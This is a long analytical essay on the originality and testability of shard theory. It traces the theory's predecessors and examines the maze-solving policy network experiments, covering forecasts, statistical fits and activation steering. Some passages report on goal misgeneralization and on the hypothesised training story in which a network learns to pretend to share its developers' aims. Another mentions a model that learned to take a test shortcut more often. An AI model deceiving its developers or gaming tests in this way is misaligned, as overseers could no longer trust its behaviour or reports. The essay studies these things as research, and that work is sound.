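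Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had asked Kulveit whether and how credit assignment would determine each subagent's share of influence. He worried that if credit went to whichever subagents were active when reward arrived, short-sighted ones would undercut those with long-term plans, much as short terms of office discourage long-term policy. Kulveit answered that Demski seemed to have a different model in mind.

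Pope and Turner answer Demski's question by saying that a part's influence comes from the reinforcement that built it. This adds substantially to the earlier multi-agent picture, but it does not remove Demski's worry. Under Udell's suggested rule of strengthening roughly the last thirty seconds of computation, a plan that succeeds next month gets no direct credit.

### A blank cortex and a hard-wired teacher

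The September essay's three assumptions about the brain closely match the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem of relatively fixed rules set by evolution. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* places the steering subsystem mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes had already published a series of posts on this view of the brain in the first half of 2022, and he gave feedback on Udell's overview.

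Chan wrote that Byrnes allowed complex drives such as disgust and awe to be built in, whereas Pope and Turner allowed only the rewards, the learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. Byrnes commented that this was confused, because he more or less endorsed Pope and Turner's view himself.

Byrnes used disgust as an example. He argued that some of it is hard-wired, some belongs to the learned world model, and some is a separately learned component, like an extra output trained on top of a network. This output interacts with a brainstem system that also receives tastes and smells directly, so a person can feel disgust at a smell without having learned to. Byrnes was less sure about obedience to authority. A child could learn from experience not to cross someone who will beat them up, but he thought simple innate reactions probably also contribute to the human tendency to form status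 hierarchies.

Pope and Turner added very little to Byrnes on the basic design of the brain, but they went further than he did on what the genome cannot do. Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* opens with a link to Byrnes's discussion of why social instincts are hard to explain, and credits several discussions with Pope. Byrnes and Turner both start from the point that the genome cannot encode in advance where the brain will store a learned concept. Byrnes took it for granted that people have innate social instincts and looked for a way the genome could produce them anyway. Turner concluded that the genome cannot hardcode many human values and biases.

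The reviewer gave this claim as an example of one that was new but confused. In the comments on Turner's essay, Kulveit had described another way he thought the genome could point fairly easily to things like sex or love for family. He argued that evolution never had to find goals in a freshly learned model of the world, because earlier animals already had circuits for specifying goals, with crude models implicit in them. In his account, as newer parts of the brain evolved, they became tied to the older parts through a few important variables, many of them signals about the state of the body.

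Kulveit's argument is compatible with Turner's premise that the genome cannot look up a learned concept. Pope and Turner also accept that some reward circuits are hard-wired, so they and Kulveit disagree about how much such circuits can specify. Turner's essay therefore draws a new inference from a problem Byrnes had already described, and that inference is only as strong as the assumption that evolution had no good substitute for looking up concepts.

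### Reinforced habits

At the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in latched boxes and found that they gradually escaped faster over repeated trials. From experiments like these he drew his law of effect, which states that a response that brings satisfaction in some situation becomes more likely when the situation recurs. B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists built a research tradition on this law. The behaviour they studied also depended on context, since a pigeon might peck only while a light was on. Skinner's method of "shaping" rewarded an animal for getting closer and closer to the behaviour he wanted, a forerunner of the hope that developers could build good values through a well-chosen schedule of rewards.

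One forum reader who interpreted everyday life through shard theory brought up another famous behaviourist experiment, in which a baby known as Little Albert learned to fear a white rat. He then became distressed at a rabbit, a dog, a seal-skin coat and a Santa Claus mask. Albert learned the fear because the experimenters paired the rat with a loud noise, not because his behaviour was rewarded. The case illustrates how a learned reaction spreads to similar situations, but it isn't evidence about the juice story's mechanism.

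The mathematics is not new either. Ronald Williams published the basic policy gradient rule, REINFORCE, in 1992, and it already used reward as a multiplier. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), a blog post by a reader who at first found the theory "slightly esoteric and confusing", derives much of it from this kind of training. The post distinguishes direct inference, in which a system works out the best action on the spot, from amortized inference, in which training stores good responses in the parameters in advance. Policy gradient methods are amortized, so on this account shards are cached behaviours. An agent that runs on cached behaviours does not need to represent the reward that produced them.

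Pope and Turner depart from the behaviourists by applying reinforcement to computations inside the learner. Skinner avoided explaining behaviour by what goes on in the mind, whereas in the juice story what the child does depends on where its world model places the juice. Psychologists had taken this step before. In the early 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever for sugar, made them ill after they ate sugar, and then tested them on the lever with no sugar available. Rats with moderate training pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the sugar. Rats with much longer training kept pressing out of habit.

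This gives a practical test of whether an animal acts for an outcome or merely repeats a rewarded response, which is the difference between a baby that wants juice and a baby with a reaching reflex. The rats went from acting for an outcome to acting from habit, the reverse of the baby's change. The two changes are compatible, because the rat result concerns a single skill in an adult animal, while the baby is still acquiring a world model. But the progression from reflex to goal is shard theory's own claim, and the rat experiments are not evidence for it.

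Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. He said its literal content was basically a reframing of the default view of many machine learning researchers, especially those sceptical of deep learning, that a neural network is just a set of heuristics.

Ngo regretted this because he thought a more useful version of the theory was possible. In that version, heuristics could combine into small subagents, and those into larger, increasingly goal-directed ones, until some pursued consequences as a committed utilitarian does. He credited the basic idea to Minsky and acknowledged that it partly fits the September essay, in which shards are collections of subshards. But Pope and Turner had also written that most shards optimize only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo thought they were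 so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards.

Another commenter agreed about the gap but was less negative. This commenter thought shard theory improved on earlier models, which described either a crude bag of heuristics or a rational agent. However, shard theory's account began with simple rules, like going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ended with shards that negotiate with each other like rational agents, without describing the stage in between. It therefore still didn't explain how simple rules produce rational agents, though the question now applied to the shards within an agent.

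Turner answered that he had always taken the "set of heuristics" view to mean "an ensemble of shallow statistical functions". He saw shards as heuristics that chain and interlock, so that intelligence gradually develops from them, and he cared especially about the order in which this happens. He agreed there was a substantial gap and said he was trying to write pseudocode for how shards might plan.

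The distinction is fair. If a network were only a pile of shallow functions, nobody should expect it to chain a reaching reflex into a search for juice behind the sofa. But Turner effectively concedes much of Ngo's complaint, because most of what would separate the two views is in the part that Turner had not finished. Pope and Turner had replaced a static description of networks with an account of how they develop, but had worked out only the early stages.

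### Learned goals that differ from reward

AI safety researchers were discussing trained systems with unintended goals well before 2022. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed the case where training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, with an internal objective that may differ from the training objective. Their standard comparison was with evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who want many other things.

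Lauro Langosco and colleagues soon provided a simple example. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin, and always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, and Turner's imagined maze agent closely resembles it.

Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned with a system that searches for ways to achieve one objective. They argued that training could favour such a system because a general search procedure is a compact way to get good results on many tasks. Pope and Turner expected training to produce many partial goals, learned in an order that matters, and often no search. They also compared AI training with a human lifetime instead of evolution. The sequence listed on the forum as *Shard Theory* includes Pope's essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for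 AGI*, which Turner later said he wished more people had read. Byrnes had already argued in 2021 that evolution was a poor analogy for how people would build advanced AI, so this change of comparison was not entirely new.

In August 2025, Turner gave himself and Quintin Pope "a bunch of points" for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He was commenting on an experiment in which a language model, after training only on answers that avoided a shortcut, took the shortcut more often. He called the result a win for the idea. As best he could tell, before *Reward is not the optimization target*, people had mostly thought of RL as a sieve that lets through any policy with a high score, and few had suggested that a system's later behaviour depends on why it took the rewarded action. He noted that Byrnes was perhaps an exception.

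Oliver Daniels disputed this. He wrote that the worry that a system might get high reward for the wrong reasons was the central point of work on goal misgeneralization and on AI systems that deceive their developers, both widely discussed before 2022. He first wrote that such systems were "maximizing" reward, but corrected the word after Turner objected that a system can score well without trying to push its score ever higher.

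A reply to Daniels suggested that the new result was different because the model had picked up a useless reflex, whereas in the earlier stories a wrong goal happened to earn reward. Daniels answered that those stories already relied on reinforcement of the system's thinking. In the usual version, a network starts out behaving mostly at random, stumbles on pretending to share its developers' aims, and gets rewarded, which strengthens the circuits that produced the pretence. People who told this story already assumed that the reasons behind a rewarded action matter.

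One commenter said the good parts of shard theory "are basically just explaining policy gradient RL to the safety community", but gave Pope and Turner credit because the community had needed the explanation. Daniels doubted that the community had needed it. He thought they had instead drawn attention to the neglected idea that developers might shape a system's goals by choosing rewards carefully. A reviewer of the essay on inner and outer alignment had earlier made a similar point about its picture of training as a chisel, saying that it didn't sound new but seemed important to keep in mind.

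Another participant in the 2025 thread gave Turner more credit. They thought the hard part of prediction is usually coming up with the hypothesis, and said the idea that reward reinforces previous computations had helped with this. Many people might have guessed the result correctly once they heard the experiment described, but they had not thought of running it. A different commenter objected that earlier researchers had already produced bad behaviour from perfectly labelled training data. Turner said he had wondered whether a model could learn to game its tests even with perfect feedback, and had encouraged research on it, but had not predicted the particular result.

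A commenter raised an objection to the idea itself, distinguishing the claim that a model's written reasoning affects how it generalizes from the claim that the underlying cause of its words does. The experiment mainly tests the first claim, while Turner's essay was about something closer to the second. Training makes certain words more likely by changing the parameters in whatever way does so most easily, and this could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the words. The policy gradient formula supports this point, since nothing in it identifies which computation was responsible. Where Turner's essay goes beyond Williams's rule, it therefore assumes that the responsible computation is usually also the easiest one to strengthen. The commenter thought this was largely true, and it is plausible, but it does not follow from the rule alone.

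Daniels saw shard theory's contribution as two useful shifts of emphasis. It stressed path dependence, the degree to which the result of training depends on its order and accidents, where others had stressed a bias towards simple solutions. It also emphasized messy heuristics over agents with one clean goal. Broader claims of novelty frustrated him because he thought they distracted from the scientific question of how path-dependent RL is.

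### Whether the new names hid the old work

The 2022 reviewer also complained that the new terms did not match those of existing research, which would make it harder for alignment researchers to find that research and for people from other fields to contribute. The reviewer suspected that LessWrong encourages this, because an author gets more credit there "for reinventing stuff under new names" than for pointing to existing work. But the reviewer thought the catchy vocabulary had also helped, by making true ideas visible to many alignment researchers and leading some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values.

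The literature Chan missed is weaker evidence for the first complaint than it looks. Sotala's posts were on the same website, used the same informal vocabulary, and had the word Chan was discussing in their titles, so new terminology can't be the main reason he overlooked them. New terminology better explains the cases where one commenter had to tell Pope and Turner about the lamprey and another recognized options from reinforcement learning, because the older work in both cases was in another field.

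The *Human Values* page shows about four times as many points for the September essay as for Kulveit's 2018 post. This seems to support the reviewer's point about incentives, but the essay may also have drawn more readers because it explained the idea better. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in the exchanges collected with Kulveit's comments that he had bounced off the 2018 post, and another user said he could not follow its model without a whole series of posts to explain it. Pope and Turner explained their idea with the example of a baby and a juice pouch. A larger site and four more years of interest in AI would also have helped them.

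The 2022 review is better evidence that the forum rewards posts that name things. One reviewer praised *Sazen* for giving a word to something the reviewer already partly understood, and another valued *Safetywashing* for supplying a useful term. The posts finished 11th and 20th in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. This doesn't show that citing older work would have earned less, but an author who wanted readers there had good reason to coin a term and little reason to spend a week first checking whether psychologists already had one.

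### Verdict by claim

In the table, "renamed" means that earlier work made substantially the same claim in other words, and "recombined" means that the parts were old but their arrangement was new. The critics discussed here offered no close predecessor for the last row. Skinner shaped behaviour with schedules of reward, but Pope and Turner hoped developers could get good values from a reward function that does not describe those values. Even Daniels, who thought others had overstated the theory's novelty, said this use of reward had been neglected.

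| Claim | Closest earlier work | What Pope and Turner added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind consists of many parts, each active in certain contexts | Minsky, Sotala, Kulveit | An origin for the parts in past reward | Recombined |
| Active parts bid for control | Sotala, research on the lamprey brain, options in RL | Bids for plans, without a rule for combining them | Renamed |
| The cortex learns from scratch under hard-wired reward circuits | Byrnes | Very little | Renamed |
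| The genome cannot hardcode many human values and biases | Byrnes on social instincts | The strong conclusion | New, and disputed |
| Reward strengthens what led to it and need not become the goal | Thorndike, Williams, Byrnes | A clear argument against assuming that trained agents seek reward | Recombined |
| Trained systems can acquire goals their designers did not intend | Hubinger and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues | Many partial goals in place of one | Recombined |
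| Reflexes grow into values by becoming tied to a world model | Behaviourist psychology, Dickinson, predictive processing | A single account running from reflex to planning, with a gap in the middle | Recombined |
| Developers can get good values from an imperfect reward by controlling when and for what they give it | Skinner's shaping | The use of reward schedules as a plan for alignment | New |

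## Did shard theory make predictions that could fail?

A new arrangement of old ideas is still useful if it makes predictions that the old ideas did not. Critics doubted that shard theory could do this, for three reasons.

Richard Ngo complained that shard theory was not even a hypothesis, which implies that it made no claim to test. A general view of what networks are like guides research but doesn't rule out any result. Lawrence Chan thought the theory made claims but that their terms were too vague. Without a working definition of a shard, two people could study the same network and disagree about whether it contained any, and no measurement would settle it. Some readers of the September essay worried that the theory's supporters could make up a history of reward to explain any familiar fact about people.

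Ngo's complaint is too strong. When a newcomer asked under the September essay for falsifiable predictions, a defender answered that the best way to refute the theory was through its assumptions. It would fail if the brain did not do reinforcement learning, or if evolution had built most of the mind as specialized modules. But the defender also admitted that the theory as a whole was hard to test by experiment. A person's shards depend sensitively on their past rewards, so many different sets of values could arise from some history, and the theory does not rule out "wide swaths of values or actions". This is reasonable for a theory of development, just as a theory of how children learn language should not rule out any human language. But the interesting predictions then have to be about which histories lead to which values, and the essay contains few of those.

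Testing the assumptions also leaves shards themselves untested. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, compared the theory to the design of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. He imagined a network in which one part builds a description of the situation, a second chooses actions, and a third, the value head, learns from reward how good the situation is. Shard theory seemed to him to describe the same design with a collection of shards in place of the value head. He doubted that this change led to any predictions beyond those that follow from "the value head is a neural network".

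### Sunflowers and pigeons

Pope and Turner anticipated the worry that shard theory could explain anything. They said the theory rules out, for example, the claim that people are timid around sunflowers, and asked how anyone's history of reinforcement would create a "sunflower-timidity-shard".

One commenter suggested how this could happen. The commenter said that people's pleasant memories of flowers are associated with calm, nature, and places that are not school, work or a busy city. The commenter thought such a history could make someone timid about nature in general, and that sunflowers could be a strong symbol of nature. The story is far-fetched, but nothing in the theory's definitions rules it out. Whether the theory rules out a behaviour seems to depend on how hard someone looks for a history that would produce it.

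The example also gives no evidence for shard theory over rival accounts of human values, because none of them predicts that people are timid around sunflowers either. Shard theory does imply that a person attacked by bees in a field of sunflowers might be nervous near sunflowers afterwards, but any psychologist who knows the case of Little Albert would expect the same. A more useful example would have been a behaviour that evolutionary psychology allows and shard theory rules out. The same commenter asked for something similar, a few shard-based explanations of human behaviour alongside explanations that do not use shards.

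Pope and Turner also acknowledged that an experiment on the sunk-cost fallacy in pigeons was evidence against them. People commit this fallacy when they continue with something because of the money or effort they have already put into it, such as sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. *Sunk Cost* (Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, 2012) is an example of how researchers test birds for it. Eight pigeons learned that one colour of key required 30 pecks for food and another required 15. The experiment continued only once the birds chose the 15-peck colour at least 90 per cent of the time. Each trial then began on the 30-peck colour, and after 5 to 25 pecks the bird could either finish the remaining pecks or switch to the other colour, which always required 15.

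A bird that wanted food for the least effort would switch after 10 pecks, because finishing would take another 20. The pigeons finished 44 per cent of the time. After 15 pecks, when finishing and switching took equal effort, they finished 71 per cent of the time.

How much this counts against shard theory depends on the source of the bias. If people learn to finish things because parents and teachers praise them for it, pigeons shouldn't show the bias, and the result is awkward for the theory. Psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton held a related view in 1999, arguing that adults overextend a cultural rule against waste and that animals and young children do not. But if reward strengthens persistence in any learner, these birds should show the bias, because they had often eaten after completing 30 pecks. However, during training the experimenters had also rewarded them equally often for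 switching partway.

Shard theory is compatible with both versions. Pope and Turner deserve credit for mentioning evidence against their view, but it counts against only one explanation they might give of sunk costs, not the general theory. To make a prediction that experiments on pigeons could refute, they would have had to specify beforehand which rewards build the habit of finishing.

### Can an informal theory make predictions?

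In 2023 the argument about testability moved from people to trained networks. In May, Turner criticized a paper on power-seeking in trained agents for assuming that a network trained on rewards comes to contain its own reward function, which it then maximizes. A critic replied that utility functions were still the best available formalism for goals and asked what Turner proposed instead. Turner answered that he was not proposing another formalism, and that lacking a better one was inconvenient but did not make the paper's assumptions realistic.

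The critic then argued more generally that it is hard to tell whether an informal claim is right. Turner used words like "motivations" without defining them. As far as the critic could see, a shard might still be a subagent with its own utility function that is active only in certain contexts, in which case shard theory would not conflict with the view it was meant to replace. The critic wanted clearer definitions and claims, not hundreds of hours of theorem-proving, and thought it a bad sign that the most precise summary of the theory came from Chan, who was outside the team.

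Turner replied that his hypothesis was informal, but that anyone could check whether the predictions he had drawn from it about a maze-solving network came true. He described the hypothesis as a set of "somewhat illegible intuitions and theories" that he used to reason about how trained systems behave in new situations. He agreed that shard theory needed more precision, and said this was why he had started the maze project.

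The reply is correct about predictions, but accurate predictions can be evidence of a forecaster's skill without being evidence for his theory. They support the theory only if other people can start from it and reach the same predictions. In Turner's case they partly could, by finding the situations in which the network earned its rewards and expecting the rewarded behaviour to be strongest in similar situations. However, this method does not specify what makes two situations similar, which turned out to matter.

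### A mouse trained to find cheese

The maze project was the most direct test of shard theory that its proponents carried out. Turner ran it with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, whom he was mentoring in the MATS programme. For their main network, they picked one that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes. Langosco's team had also trained the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

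The mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze between 3 and 25 squares wide. The network takes a picture of the whole maze as input and outputs the mouse's next move. It has about 3.5 million parameters and no memory of earlier moves. Its 15 convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every point of the picture. The only reward during training was 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. Training continued until the mouse got the cheese almost every time. Turner's team then examined what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere.

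Many of these mazes contain what the team called a decision square, a fork where one path leads to the cheese and another to the top-right corner. In training, heading for the corner was nearly always a good start, but a mouse that only went there would often have missed the cheese, which could be on any of up to 25 squares in that area. This makes the setup more informative than CoinRun, where running to the right-hand end always collected the coin.

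### What people forecast

At the start of March 2023, about ten days before publishing any results, Turner posted a list of questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). He invited readers to answer with probabilities so that nobody could later claim to have known the results all along, and he committed to publishing them whether or not they confirmed his hunches. The team had also been writing down its own predictions as it worked.

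One question offered three descriptions of the network and asked for probabilities adding up to 100 per cent. Four readers gave figures:

| Reader | One objective that the network plans for | Several goals, active in different contexts | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | depends on the definition | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D, who had studied a network trained on another game | 80% | 15% | 5% |

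The readers did not agree in advance, and the one who expected a single objective had a real chance of being wrong. Another question was less well designed because it asked about the researchers' judgement rather than the network. Readers had to give the probability that the team would *conclude* that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Five readers gave at least 60 per cent. Reader A wrote only "conclude what you want", which was a fair criticism.

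Several readers described the outcome quite accurately without using shard theory. One expected the network to learn two simple rules: go right in general, and go to the cheese when it is near. The reader also thought that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter more than path length, because convolutional filters can learn it more easily, but cautioned that they had talked to the team and might have heard too much. Reader A expected several competing algorithms, with cheese-seeking winning below some distance and other heuristics beyond it.

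The team's own forecasts are harder to grade. Turner promised to publish them in a retrospective, and the post announcing the results gave only a few. The imaginary maze agent he had described in November 2022, with its two learned habits, resembled the real mouse. He also made a more specific forecast, that straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's choice even after allowing for path length. Testing this was the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began.

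The forecast that the mouse would only sometimes get the cheese was much safer, because Langosco and colleagues had already published a graph of how much reward their maze agents collected when the cheese moved. The team had also seen videos of the agents before starting its experiments.

One commenter wanted the team to also write down what it expected if a given assumption were true and if it were false. Otherwise, the commenter argued, the team could explain away any wrong prediction while keeping the assumptions it was most attached to.

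### What the mouse did

Turner, Mini, Grietzer and two colleagues announced their results on 11 March 2023 in the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, and a more formal paper followed in October. In mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese about 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise it usually went to the top-right region, even in one maze where it had come within three squares of the cheese. In a few mazes it went to neither place.

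The question was whether the choice followed a pattern. In the October paper, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, fitted a statistical model to about 5,000 mazes, using three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line;
- from the decision square to the cheese, along the path;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

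Using the three distances, the model correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese in 82.4 per cent of the mazes it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "yes" would have been right in 71.4 per cent, so the model made over a third fewer errors. The findings were mostly the same in over a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

The distance from the cheese to the corner had the strongest effect. In one example the mouse detoured four squares for cheese near the corner, while in another it would not detour two squares for cheese farther from it. This fits shard theory well, because reward had strengthened cheese-seeking only near the top right, and cheese-seeking was strongest there.

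Turner's forecast about straight-line distance did less well. At first the team reported the effect as a success for shard theory, since an agent that simply discounts later rewards should care only about how many steps away the cheese is. Then Dan Braun, a reader, warned that such estimates are unreliable when the variables are closely correlated. In these mazes the straight-line and path distances from decision square to cheese had a correlation of 0.89. Grietzer found in a more careful analysis in April that dropping the straight-line distance barely reduced the statistical model's accuracy. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it made no difference. The team downgraded the evidence to weak, and Turner said he should not have made the effect a headline result. The October paper nevertheless reported the effect again, as evidence that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's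 pursuit of it.

The team also wrongly expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the decision square was close to the top-right corner, because such situations are more like those in which it had earned rewards. In the first analysis the effect ran the other way, and the team wrote that it was confused. In the April analysis, the decision square's distance from the corner did not by itself help predict the mouse's choice, and the team attributed the earlier reversal to a statistical artefact. That explains the reversal, but the predicted effect was still missing.

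Shard theory's vagueness about similarity matters here. A situation can resemble the training mazes because the cheese is near the corner, which mattered a lot; because the mouse is near the corner, which apparently didn't matter at all; or because the mouse is near the cheese, which mattered to some degree. Shard theory gave the team a reason to look at all three but no way to tell which would matter.

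The team also misread its own evidence. It had expected the network to have a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had treated mazes that fit neither as exceptions. Shortly before publishing, it realized the network's goals were richer than those two. This kind of mistake is easy to make when people can only grade a forecast informally.

### Looking inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network contains anything like a shard, so the team also looked at its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a picture into a move. About halfway through, the network produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. The team identified, by eye, eleven channels that tracked the cheese.

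To check whether these channels carried information only about the cheese, the team replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In tests on 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was elsewhere. This suggests that the channels carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location. An earlier version of the test, which averaged over all the moves in a maze, had found a smaller difference, and Turner thought the numbers were a bit weak as support for the hypothesis.

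Next the team edited the channels. Setting a single number in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. This worked well in the upper right and less well elsewhere. Before the results came out, one reader had predicted with 75 per cent confidence that editing under a tenth of the activations would not steer the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes even a third of the time. The team later roughly estimated that editing about eleven numbers succeeded 50 per cent of the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, so the prediction held only for the bottom right.

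For a more systematic measure, Mini and colleagues took the probability of each correct move along the direct path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean:

normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of moves and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The mean allows a fair comparison between near and distant squares. On 13-by-13 mazes, the mean averaged 0.647 over all squares when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. If every move on a ten-move path had probability 0.695, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong turn only about 3 per cent of the time, although it could correct a wrong turn and still arrive. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

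The team also calculated a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations at every later step made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time. Adding it did very little. A vector from one maze usually worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place. Grietzer suggested that the subtraction prevented the network from detecting cheese at that spot. If so, adding the vector would do nothing, because the network could already detect the cheese.

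His explanation strengthens an objection that a commenter raised about channel 55. The team had described the channel as part of the mouse's cheese-seeking motivation, but the commenter thought it more likely that the channel just recorded where the cheese was. Moving a person's lunch to another room would change where they walk without changing how hungry they are. Turner answered that motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation, so he counted as motivation a circuit that draws the mouse towards wherever the cheese appears to be. Grietzer gave a more specific reason, that several of the channels seemed to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The team found that channels 42 and 55 affected the mouse differently, which is some evidence for separate subshards, but said it did not yet understand how the rest of the network used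 any of these channels.

At the end of March, Turner reported a second vector that, when added, drew the mouse to the top-right corner. Combining it with the cheese vector gave limited but substantial control over each tendency separately. This is better evidence that the network contains distinct parts for the two goals, because an edit can't simply hide a corner as it might hide the cheese.

### What result would have counted against the theory?

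Turner considered the maze results strong evidence for shard theory. In a comment, he argued that they refuted the most confident versions of the view that RL selects very strongly for goals that maximize training reward. The network had learned to go to the corner, even though doing so does not maximize reward in training. Another reader asked whether anyone held such a view, since it would imply that training should nearly always produce a network that simply memorized its training data.

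A mouse that always went for the cheese would have contradicted Turner's forecast, but probably not shard theory. When one critic asked about a setup in which the cheese appeared on 25 random squares throughout the maze, the team replied that this might well produce something closer to an agent with "a global cheese-shard". An agent with a single goal can therefore count as having one shard that is always active. A mouse that went to the cheese or the corner at random, regardless of the maze's layout, would have been harder to reconcile with the theory, since shards are supposed to depend on context.

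The result most damaging to shard theory would have been a network that searched through possible routes and scored them all by one fixed measure. The team thought that deep convolutional networks could hardly represent search at all, so the experiment had little chance of finding such a network. It could show that a network with several context-dependent goals exists, but not that RL tends to produce such networks when it could also produce a planner.

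The same critic proposed a better test using DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to train its policy. The critic offered even odds that a mouse trained this way would get the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time in the test mazes, and gave a 20 per cent chance that it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. The team replied that the first result would be somewhat surprising and the second very surprising. The two sides expected different results, but the discussion ended without anyone running the experiment.

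The critic also asked where the mouse would go when it missed the cheese in a new maze, if the cheese had appeared in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner during training. The reply leaned towards the mouse going far to the right and ending up either high or low, but acknowledged that the mouse might also have two separate corner shards, or something else entirely. A theory of how rewards produce shards should answer this kind of question, especially here, where the experimenters had designed the training and knew every reward.

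Opponents could also explain the results after the fact. In April the team described a utility function that might fit the mouse's behaviour. The mouse would gain a little value on each turn for being close to the corner and a fixed bonus for the cheese, would care less about later rewards, and would not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. The team doubted that this explanation would survive detailed testing but thought it deserved a fair try. Turner has argued, correctly, that one can nearly always invent a reward function to rationalize behaviour after seeing it. One can do the same with shards, so forecasts made in advance matter for both sides. *Definitive confirmation of shard theory*, a spoof post of 1 April 2023, included a serious request that readers stop arguing in huge comment threads about speculative approaches and see how well they could predict alignment results today.

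Some readers could not see what the mazes had to do with shard theory. One called the March post well informed but saw no connection except that Team Shard had done the work. Turner replied by listing some of the theory's claims, such as that an agent's goals depend on context and consist of smaller parts, and wrote, "we looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them." He said he would not have tried the project without the theory, though he had not yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved.

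The reader had a point, because the team's methods did not depend on shard theory. Anyone who thought a network might have learned two habits could have fitted the same statistical model and edited the same channels. The abstract of the October paper describes "multiple context-dependent goals" and does not mention shards. Shard theory did lead Turner to a good experiment, but the results support the modest claim that trained networks can have several goals much more than they support any account of how shards form, bid or combine.

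### Later tests

In September 2024 a forum post returned to the maze agent, starting from Chan's summary of shards as context-activated influences on decisions. It reported that closeness to the cheese had the most effect in the network's later layers, especially the layer just before the output that estimates future reward. This adds detail about where the network uses the information, but under such a broad definition of a shard, almost any network that behaves differently near cheese would contain one.

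Another forum proposal tried to define shards precisely enough that researchers could search for them. Pope and Turner group computations by the similarity of the reinforcement events behind them, and in a neural network each such event is a change to the parameters. The proposal suggested collecting these changes during RL training and breaking them down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns to rebuild each item in a large collection from a few recurring components. Each component would count as a shard. Different researchers would then find the same shards in the same network, as Chan had asked. But the changes are so large that storing enough of them takes a great deal of memory, and the autoencoder might be too large to train. There may also be no small set of recurring components to find.

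In a discussion under *peligrietzer's shortform*, Grietzer's page of brief notes, participants considered how to tell a shard-like agent from one that pursues reward. One imagined a game agent that finds red potions, which let it jump higher but reduce the reward it gets for everything else. Training should eventually remove the habit of drinking them. The participant wondered whether it would also push the agent towards forming an internal concept of reward, so that it would act more like a reward maximizer when it later met a different, green potion. The test is attractive because it would show how changing the agent's history changes its goals, whereas the maze team worked backwards from a finished network.

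The clearest contrast to the mouse is a network that plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) describes how a recurrent network, one with a memory, plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Certain channels mark the direction in which the network will push a box from each square. These marks form paths, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using a learned model of what each move does. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

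The Sokoban network shows that training can produce something much closer to search than what the maze team found. This is consistent with shard theory, since Pope and Turner expect learners to acquire planning. It leaves open whether a planning network has one fixed goal, because the goal in Sokoban is always the same. Researchers could test this by training a similar network on mazes where the cheese stays near one corner, then moving the cheese elsewhere.

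## Does shard theory fit the evidence about human values?

The maze experiments tested trained networks, so they could not show whether people acquire values in the way Pope and Turner describe. The evidence on people comes from genetics, psychology and neuroscience, and most of the argument has been about how closely genes can shape values. Pope and Turner think genes supply simple rewards and a way of learning, and that most of the rest comes from experience. Their critics think genes shape particular values much more closely.

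### Can genes point to a concept?

Turner's essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* begins with a problem in AI. Suppose a developer wants a system to value trees, and plans to write a program that reads off how many trees the system believes there are. Before training, nobody knows which parts of the network will come to represent trees, or in what form, so nobody can write the program. Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle in a brain:

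1. People learn concepts such as death or cheating during their lives, and probably store them in the cortex.
2. The place and form of storage vary. Even the broad area that handles language differs from person to person.
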